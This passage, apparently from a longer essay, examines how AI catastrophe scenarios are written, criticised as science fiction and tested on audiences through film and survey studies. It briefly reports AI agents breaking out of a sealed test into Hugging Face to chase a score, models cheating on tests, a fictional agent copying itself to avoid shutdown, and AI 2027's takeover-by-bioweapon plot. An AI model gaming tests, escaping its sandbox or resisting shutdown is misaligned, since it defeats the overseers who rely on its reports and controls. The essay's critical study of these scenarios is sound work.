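A branching story is quicker to read than several separate ones. It tells most of the events once and splits at a decision, as AI 2027 does with its two endings, so readers can see what the decision changes. But it covers a narrower range of futures, because every ending depends on the shared part. If that part has eight steps at 80% each, there is only a 17% chance that the world reaches the split, however many endings follow it. Two endings of similar length may also look equally likely even when the writer doesn't think they are.

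A writer can instead keep one story and state the general claim before it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is organised this way. It first defines the event $E$, that any one of three permanent endpoints occurs, and only then examines pathways. If $C$ is a particular catastrophe and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after it, then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

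The last term covers everything outside the story, such as people gradually and permanently losing power without a catastrophe. Proving that the story can't happen removes the first term but not the last.

The preface to Ruth Pell's story might read:

> Companies may soon be unable to switch off the AI agents that run essential services. An agent could resist, a thief could take control of it, or the services could fail without it. This story follows the first possibility. We would be surprised if events happened exactly this way.

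The preface weakens the story somewhat, because it gives away the plot and opens with the sort of abstract statement that the rewrite was meant to replace. It also makes the author harder to prove wrong, since "something like this" can fit many events, so the writer should say which events would not count. Richard, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, thought most detailed futures are meant to claim only that something like them will happen, and saw a risk that readers would mistake the details for the claim. A preface reduces that risk only for people who read it. Even when the Prince of Wales made a general claim with no story attached, headline writers added the grey goo.

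## Meeting the charge of science fiction

People usually associate AI with Skynet. In September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed the fear that AI would take control of nuclear weapons and unleash killer robots, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He also warned that the most powerful models already pose significant cybersecurity risks. Two weeks earlier, he had used an older story to criticize AI companies, telling them not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

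People who call a catastrophe story science fiction may mean that the event is impossible, that the story skips the hard physical steps, that its author worked backwards from an ending, or that it distracts from present harms and advertises AI companies' products. A writer who treats these four complaints as one will often answer the wrong one. For example, footnotes can fill in missing steps, but they won't persuade a reader who thinks the whole subject is advertising.

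### "It can't happen"

Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, says there is a 0% chance of an AI doomsday (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*), a much stronger claim than most sceptics make. He has also called such fears a "distraction" without a scientific basis (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has a better argument against the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. That forecast relies on machines building machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can say what operations this would take, because anyone who knew would have built such a machine already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this reasoning would rule out forecasting any invention before someone had invented it. Developers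 also trained today's models without first listing the operations inside them, and found out afterwards what the models could do. Hattiangadi's argument is stronger if her point is only that the 2030 date is poorly supported.

Kokotajlo replies to this kind of dismissal that sounding strange is poor evidence of being false. Strangeness counts against a forecast only if false forecasts sound strange more often than true ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. So a reader shouldn't reject a claim about what AI will be able to do merely because it sounds like a film. But a takeover story also contains many claims about what presidents and armies will do, and the record gives much less reason to trust those.

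The linguist Emily Bender objects that current AI tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). This is a good objection to a story about a resentful robot, but it doesn't affect an argument in which the AI needs no feelings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were pursuing a test score.

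### The missing physical steps

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, has always assumed that machines could become better than the best people. But in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes disloyal and then only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing.

His main example is the race ending of *AI 2027*. In it, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. The account gives little more detail than this. A reader might ask how the AI tested a weapon that had to work on billions of people on the first attempt, or why no hospital laboratory noticed an infection that almost everybody had.

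Kaveh thinks people who write such scenarios treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked, or like a chessboard. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But in the physical world, moving the material for a machine civilisation across the globe takes a long time, and an attacker has to prepare a worldwide attack without being caught. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* calls the idea of AI killing everyone a "popular sci-fi cliché" and argues that it wouldn't be easy. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

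*AI 2027* has a partial answer. In its scenario, governments that trust the AI spend several years building factories in the open, so the AI doesn't have to build them in secret. This explains how most of the material is moved, but the story then depends on the AI's ability to persuade people, which is just as hard to check. Open construction also doesn't explain the secret weapon. Advocates can also reply that 800,000 scattered survivors would be little comfort. Kaveh's objection is strong against the claim that "AI kills everyone by 2030" but weaker against a disaster on the scale of a war, which needs less material and less precise timing.

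In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the story's assumptions and asks what else would follow from them. If AI can cure most diseases by 2030, the victims should have some of that technology too. Buterin imagines tiny air filters inside the body, and a system that goes straight from the discovery of a new pathogen to instructions for tuning people's immune systems against it. It's fair to expect any writer to give the defender the same advances as the attacker, or to explain why the defender lacks them. *AI 2027* does explain this, since the attacker is also running the defences by then.

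### Starting from the ending

In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Mike Pearl (2026) says that speculative writers start from an apocalyptic ending and then write only the steps that lead there. Pearl has published a book of imagined disasters himself, so the criticism partly covers his own work. He told his readers not to base decisions on his scenarios, but they took them as predictions anyway, and some asked him for advice.

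Pearl was reacting to *Europe 2031*, a scenario by eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. It opens with a woman called Caroline splashing cold water on her face with shaking hands. She fails to convince Europe to act in time, and the continent ends up defenceless against AI-powered hackers.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deny working backwards, at least for their first ending, and Pearl bases his claim about other writers mostly on his own experience as a writer. Working backwards is also not a flaw in itself. A fault tree starts with the accident too, but it can include every route to that accident, whereas a novelist keeps only one.

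A writer can repair much of this by explaining, at each step, what would most likely have stopped the story and why it didn't. Readers should be suspicious if the only thing that could have stopped it is the policy the writer recommends. *Europe 2031* says that Europe could still have changed course in 2026 if it had found the will for "drastic measures". Perhaps it could have, but hackers might also have failed because a bank updated its software.

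Pearl does think these stories can clear away "mental fog" when people talk about an outcome without considering what it would take to get there.

### Distraction and advertising

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx makes the fourth complaint. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) argues that generative AI is harming people today and that nobody needs to waste time on science-fiction scenarios. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) adds that stories of escaping agents and the end of civilisation attract press coverage and impress investors, because a product that might destroy the world sounds very powerful. Marx sees the companies themselves, and what they do to the environment, as the greater threat.

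The complaint is a few years old. After AI executives made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, a Scientific American article accused company labs of directing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. More recently, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

The advertising charge gives readers a good reason to discount what companies say, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. If a company would give a warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence either way. Readers have to rely on other evidence, some of which comes from people with nothing to sell. Hugging Face's staff detected the July break-in, and outside investigators documented it. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be nice to dismiss believers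 in imminent superintelligence as charlatans, but that they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

People on both sides of the debate also have commercial motives. Huang suggests that AI leaders who talk about doomsday have "ulterior reasons", yet he sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI, including one by the investor Marc Andreessen. He wants AI developed faster and with less regulation, and he links cautious critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Marx wants regulation of the harms AI does now. Andreessen and Marx would disagree about almost any AI law, but both can call an extinction story science fiction.

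Researchers can test the distraction charge because it is a claim about attention, and survey experiments so far have not found that reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. News coverage and legislators' time might still be limited, even if concern isn't. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks many AI risks are real, says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has already made the situation worse.

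Some readers suspect that warnings about AI are advertising because the people giving them seem so calm. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince others that they are. He cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and sounded to Wennerberg like someone sharing a fun fact. Most people who believed that would be terrified. Wennerberg points out that nobody doubts the sincerity of protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates, although people may doubt their sanity. This is one blogger's impression, but it suggests that writers who want to be believed should leave some of their fear in.

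### The villain, the fight and the survivors

Nick Bostrom, whose question about extinction films Yudkowsky borrowed, called the underlying problem *good-story bias* in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories and underestimate the likelihood of dull ones. Bostrom advised becoming less confident in dramatic possibilities and more confident in boring ones.

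A thriller usually needs a villain, a struggle and somebody left alive at the end. The argument about AI may contain none of them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't hate people, but they are in the way of its factories. If it is far more capable than they are, it wins before they know there is a fight, and nobody survives. A film-maker who needs an audience will give the machine a grudge and a weakness the hero can exploit. Viewers can then rightly reject both and mistakenly believe they have rejected the argument.

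Bostrom's advice is not entirely comfortable for advocates, however, because the boring futures include those in which progress slows or inspectors and insurers catch most of the failures. Wennerberg noticed something similar in *AI 2040*, which gives the option of not building superintelligence a few short paragraphs, while in its recommended plan people greet superintelligence with champagne at an End Of The World Party. He suspects, though nobody can check this, that people who predict an apocalypse slightly enjoy it.

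Bostrom didn't measure the bias, so his advice gives a direction for the correction and no amount.

### *Slaughterbots*

The short film *Slaughterbots*, released in 2017, is old enough to compare with events. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, a company head demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into a dummy's skull. He tells the audience that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill members of Congress and student activists picked out from social media. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the film combines technologies that already exist.

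Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied within weeks in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He didn't dispute that people could build small armed drones, but he attacked four assumptions that the plot needed. He also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists from making crude weapons.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2018). Their main argument was that if each weapon finds its own target, a small group can launch as many as it can afford without an operator for each one. That would make cheap drones weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that the record of earlier arms treaties contradicted Scharre's view of a ban.

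Events up to the end of 2025, mostly in Ukraine, support each side on different points.

| Assumption Scharre attacked | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce small killer drones as weapons of mass destruction | Russia and Ukraine each built huge numbers, mainly to hit soldiers and vehicles one at a time. A UN commission found in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson were crimes against humanity. |
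| No defence will work | Jamming stopped many drones, and both armies hung nets over roads, much like the chicken wire Scharre had suggested. Drones guided through fibre-optic cable then got past the jamming. |
| Governments can't keep the weapons from terrorists | Armed groups in several countries made their own from commercial parts, so they had no need to steal military ones. |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | The best-known surprise attack was by a state. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks hidden inside Russia. |

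Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. These figures support both the film's prediction that cheap drones would become very effective and Scharre's view that they wouldn't be unstoppable.

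The war has hardly tested the claim about scale, because most of these drones still had a human pilot. An army that needs a trained pilot for each attack can't do what the film's attackers did. Whether the claim is right depends on how well drones can eventually choose targets without a pilot. A critic in 2017 could have identified that as the main question without calling the film science fiction.

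### Does the label matter?

Campaigners worry that a resemblance to *The Terminator* makes a warning easy to dismiss. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied how science fiction relates to American attitudes to "killer robots" in a survey experiment, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). Contrary to what campaigners might expect, people who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the pattern was strongest among the heaviest consumers of science fiction.

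This is only a correlation, though. People who distrust armed machines may like watching robot films, and researchers can't randomly assign people to watch them over a lifetime. Young and Carpenter also asked about a weapons policy. They didn't test whether a particular warning loses credibility when an opponent calls it science fiction, which a scenario writer would want to know.

Researchers have done more work on stories that they label as fiction. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall, and told some that it was true and others that it was invented. The label generally did not affect how absorbed readers became, and more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined the results of dozens of experiments on persuasion by stories. They found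 small average effects on beliefs (a correlation of about 0.17) and attitudes (about 0.19), and mixed results on whether fiction persuaded less than fact.

Markus Appel and Barbara Malečkar (2012) added a third label by introducing the same story as fact, fiction or a fake. Fiction persuaded readers about as well as fact, and the fake persuaded them less. Readers apparently accept invention but object to attempts to deceive them. If this carries over to AI, the label "science fiction" should do little damage when it means "made up" and much more when it means "a company's trick". Marx's charge would then deserve the most attention, even though it has the least bearing on whether the event can happen.

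### Labels, robots and footnotes

Writers can label the story as invented. This is honest and seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, so the label protects readers less than one might hope, as Pearl found when his readers asked for advice. A useful label should also include how likely the writers think the events are.

Writers can also leave out human-like robots. The argument doesn't need them, and readers may object to the robots instead of the argument. Ruth Pell's story has only software that repairs faults it has caused. But critics will still imagine robots even if the writer leaves them out. Marcus called parts of *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although its AIs spend most of the plot doing research in data centres.

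Citing a source for each step is the most useful remedy, but it can easily mislead. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus complains that AI 2027's graphs and citations make a thriller look like science, and that it gives no estimate of how likely other scenarios are. A source usually shows that one part of a story is possible, but rarely that the parts would fit together. Russell's statement at the end of *Slaughterbots* had this weakness, since every component could exist and the attack could still fail.

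A writer can deal with this by saying where each source stops. For Ruth Pell's story, the notes might look like this:

| Step | What a source supports | What the writer has added |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cause faults to raise their scores | METR found models cheating on tests in ways they knew users wouldn't want | That they would do it on a live electricity network |
| Agents copy themselves to a contractor's computers | Agents broke into Hugging Face from a sealed test | That they would copy themselves, and do it to avoid being switched off |
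| Substations trip one by one | Nothing yet; ask a power engineer | The whole step |
| Twelve regions lose power by breakfast | Nothing | The number, and the failure of every manual override |

The table makes the story look weaker, and the weakness is in the physical steps near the end, where Kaveh would look for it. *AI 2027* would benefit from a similar table, because none of its five research supplements is about how the AI kills nearly everyone.

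## Testing whether an audience changed its mind

Notes that mark where each source stops could reassure readers or put them off, and the only way to find out which is to show the story to people and measure what happens. Researchers have rarely done this well for stories of catastrophe. Studies of released films mostly had to rely on people who chose to watch, and several studies of AI warnings have no comparison group.

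### How to set up a test

Suppose the writer of Ruth Pell's story recruits 1,200 people, and a computer randomly assigns each person to read one of three texts of similar length: the story, a plain warning about AI in electricity networks, or an article about beekeeping. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, anxiety and knowledge of AI, and in traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

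Comparing the story with the beekeeping article shows whether the story changes readers' minds at all, and comparing it with the plain warning shows whether the story form adds anything.

The questions should measure belief, concern and action separately. "What is the chance that AI agents will black out several regions in the next ten years?" measures belief, and "How worried are you about this?" measures concern. To measure action, it is better to offer people something to do, such as signing a real petition, than to ask what they intend to do. A story might make a blackout feel dreadful without making it seem more likely, and a single "awareness" score would hide that difference.

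The writer should then question the same people again a month later, because someone who has just read about a man on an oxygen machine may be reporting a mood rather than a changed belief. If the people who disliked the story drop out before the second round, its effect will seem to last longer than it does.

Many studies skip the comparison group and question the same people before and after a story. The change they find has two parts:

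$$\text{change in readers} = \text{effect of the story} + \text{effect of everything else}$$

The news that week, or answering the same question twice, can also change readers' estimates. A comparison group that doesn't read the story is subject to the same influences. If readers' average estimate rises from 10% to 18% while the comparison group's rises from 10% to 15%, the story added about three points, whereas a before-and-after study without a comparison group would have put the effect at eight.

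Small effects need large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, a test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. The As-If Machine's effect on closeness, about 0.36 compared with reading an expert's story, would need about 125 people per group. An effect of 0.1 would need 1,600. With 400 people per text, the test of Ruth's story could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 but would often miss anything smaller.

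### *The Day After* and its 80 million viewers

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about families in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that more than 80 million Americans watched it. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and conservatives complained of propaganda before they had seen it. Because the date was public, researchers could question people before the broadcast, which is rarely possible with a real disaster.

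*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a telephone survey that reached 510 people before the film and 418 after it, all on the night of the broadcast. It found no change in support for a mutual freeze, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in how likely or how severe people thought a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favoured President Reagan, whose arms build-up the film's supporters hoped to discredit. The share of people who refused to say whether Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Interviewing everyone on one evening left almost no time for other news to interfere, but the survey could not detect an effect that took a week of conversation to develop.

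Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film and found no measurable effect on the nuclear policies people preferred. The samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the interviews took place from minutes to months after the broadcast. People thought about nuclear war more after watching, but this faded within several weeks. They also became gloomier about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Feldman and Sigelman found that people expected less from shelters, medical care and food supplies than before.

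A frightening film could plausibly leave those preferences unchanged. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so support had limited room to grow. The film also took no position on how to prevent the war it showed, so a viewer could become more afraid of nuclear war and still think that more missiles were the best way to prevent one. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it, without telling them what the study was about. Only those who had watched became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. Their views on arms control didn't change, and Nelson and Slem's explanation is that those views also depended on beliefs the film didn't address, such as what the Soviet Union wanted and whether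 nuclear superiority mattered.

Writers on AI face the same gap. A reader convinced by Ruth's story that a blackout would be terrible may still think regulation would make things worse.

### When people who didn't watch change too

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people in their homes two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. They found a good deal of change. People felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less keen to. But they were also more likely to intend to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

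Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in people's sense of political power and in how likely they thought nuclear war was, which seems to contradict Fiske's conclusion that the film had essentially no effect on either. But many of the changes they found occurred in the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched, so they are hard to credit to the film itself. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and controversy around the film had their own effect. That is plausible, since Fiske reports that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. The Soviet Union also walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which gave viewers and non-viewers another reason to be pessimistic.

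Slow trends can mislead in the same way. Powell notes in a master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* appeared. A researcher who compared surveys from early 1983 and early 1984 might have concluded that the film reassured people.

People who don't watch are a useful comparison group only if the film hasn't affected them indirectly. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, found that students who hadn't seen the film became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, while viewers did not. Steyaert suggests that the publicity may have made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but in less negative terms than the film did. Anyone who compared the groups only afterwards would have concluded that viewers had changed their minds, although part of the difference came from non-viewers becoming more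 favourable.

Viewers also differ from non-viewers before the film starts. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation, reports that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, and that watching had no effect. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards could easily have concluded that the film made them feel more in control.

The wording of a question also matters. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But it made no difference when the researchers asked people to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, so the study could be quoted for or against the film's influence.

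Viewers mostly took modest action after *The Day After*. According to Fiske, some called a free telephone number or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly for information. Crossen and colleagues, who also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, found no new mass campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless cite the film as one that succeeded in mobilising the public and affecting its opinion. The studies offer evidence that it drew attention and, to some extent, affected people's intentions, but not that it changed their opinions about policy.

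### More worried and less convinced

The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows climate change shutting down ocean currents and causing an ice age in the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed Americans about it and estimated that 21 million adults, about one in ten, had seen it in a cinema. Among viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who hadn't seen the film. The difference remained when he controlled for people's politics and backgrounds, but viewers could still have differed from non-viewers in ways he didn't measure.

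He found no change in American opinion as a whole, because any effect would have been too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect reliably. Even if the film caused the entire 11-point gap, a change of 11 points in a tenth of the population would move the national figure by only about one point.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) asked people who went to see the film in Britain about belief and concern separately. Viewers came out more worried about climate change, and also about environmental problems the film isn't about, such as radioactive waste. But they thought extreme events were less likely to result from climate change than people did before seeing it. Viewers also had trouble telling the science from the invention. Many wanted to act but didn't know what they could do.

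The drop in belief may have come from the film's exaggeration. Someone who has just watched New York freeze solid in an afternoon may decide that scientists who talk of sudden change are exaggerating too. This is a guess, and the viewers had chosen to see the film, so people who hadn't chosen it might react differently. Still, the result suggests that a single question about concern is not enough to test a story about AI. Readers could become more anxious about AI but less convinced that it could ever take over, and the story would count as a success if the study measured only concern.

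### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The best-designed test of AI warnings used news headlines rather than stories. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risk, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

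People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, people who read the headlines rated that impact 0.11 points higher than people who read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

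Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the 69 effects existed, three or four tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance ($69 \times 0.05 \approx 3.5$), so they corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed that threshold ($p = 0.051$). The drop also did not reappear, so it is weak support for the distraction charge.

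The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about worry, because the reported ratings concern what AI can cause, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. A person can think misinformation is almost certain and still be very worried about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks, but in the third experiment they rated present harms as more likely and more within AI's capability, while rating the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

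The capability question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that this mixed likelihood with impact and added separate questions from the second experiment onwards. They also asked some participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main results don't cover those questions.

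*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions' funding and attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require tracking budgets, hearings and news coverage, which a survey of readers cannot do.

### Twenty points at Harvard

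In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for expecting extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing him out and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

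That jump is large mostly because of how the survey recorded answers. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and six went down.

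Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift. The ratio compares a model fitted to the observed 29 rises and six falls with one in which rises and falls are equally likely. It is strong evidence that the changes weren't random, but it doesn't identify their cause. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt awkward about doubting a speaker standing in front of them. The ratio also isn't evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

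The missing comparison group is less of a problem here than it was for *The Day After*, since little else happened to the audience in that hour. The bigger problem is that 93% of the 89 people already agreed, before Soares spoke, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability of extinction in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results overstate its effect.

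The most useful result for a writer is the difference between newcomers and experts. The 15 people who had heard "a little" about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show that experts became more sceptical, but it makes sense that an hour of argument changes someone's estimate less if they have already heard most of it.

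### Counting only the rises

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested news articles and videos on American and Dutch adults. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

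Every participant estimated the probability of extinction just before seeing a warning about it, then answered the same question again, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. Georgiadis didn't ask them again later to test how long the rise lasted. Otto points to earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that doesn't show whether this one did.

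The study also asked people to list and rank possible causes of extinction, and found that "awareness" of AI increased in 40% of them on average. This number is hard to interpret because the study counted anyone who ranked AI higher the second time as a success, but grouped people who ranked it lower with people who didn't change, under "no effect". If the warnings did nothing, but careless answers led 30% of participants to move AI up and 30% to move it down, the study would still have reported that the warnings worked on 30%. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, raised this problem for the probability question, and Otto replied that the full paper also gives average changes. Those averages, such as the rise of 6.8 points, are better evidence.

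Videos had an effect 4.8 points larger than articles, but their speakers and arguments were also different. Commenters disagreed about why a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking did so well. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results, and that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat, who speaks very smoothly. One clip isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a researcher would have to record the same script with different speakers.

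Wilson did test a story in *Effective AI Outreach*. He randomly gave 100 Americans, including 20 friends and family members, one of four short texts: a report that experts are worried, an explanation of how AI can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. The story scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 to 1.52 for the others. Random assignment makes the comparison fair in principle, but with 25 people per text the study could reliably detect only very large differences, and chance could explain the ones it found ($p = 0.18$). People also spent two and a half times as long on the story survey as on the one about experts.

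Wilson's main claim is that reading any of the texts raises concern, because 79% of participants said they became more concerned. He asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern, rather than measuring it before and after. They could choose one answer for "less", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more". Some of the 79% surely did become more concerned, but others may have picked "slightly more" to be helpful. Wilson can't tell them apart without a control group that read something unrelated.

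### Which message comes last

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

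This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would all rate as "quite compelling" if they judged them one by one. But it measures only relative appeal, so one message would rank last even if all 18 persuaded people or none did. The ranking is useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but a novelist would learn very little from it about whether a book on extinction would change anyone's mind.

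A theme's score also depends on the three messages chosen to represent it. One mental health message was a one-sentence story whose narrator found AI a good therapist at first but ended up unsure what was real. It did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which would otherwise have scored around the middle. That story is too short to be a fair test of storytelling, just as three sentences about extinction are too short to be a fair test of a 70-page scenario.

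Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with this ranking. People can raise their estimate of what AI could do after reading headlines about extinction and still find a message about their children more compelling.

### Ticket sales and views

No randomised test of *AI 2027*, either as text or as video, appears to have been published. This gap is striking because *AI 2027* is the best-known forecast scenario about AI and was meant to start a public conversation. The closest thing is a tiny experiment reported on LessWrong. *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people from a LessWrong chat group to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made a breakthrough in AI. This may have raised their estimates of cooperation.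 But each group had only about 21 people, all from a community that already discusses AI risk, so the result does little more than justify a larger experiment.

Without tests, people often cite audience size. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and worries about AI risk, turned *AI 2027* into a YouTube video in 2025, and it has had millions of views. A view shows only that someone started the video, not whether they finished it, believed it, already agreed with it, or had watched it before. Comments are no better as evidence, since people who felt nothing rarely write one. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the media attention *AI 2027* received will lead to public action, and the view count doesn't show whether they are right.

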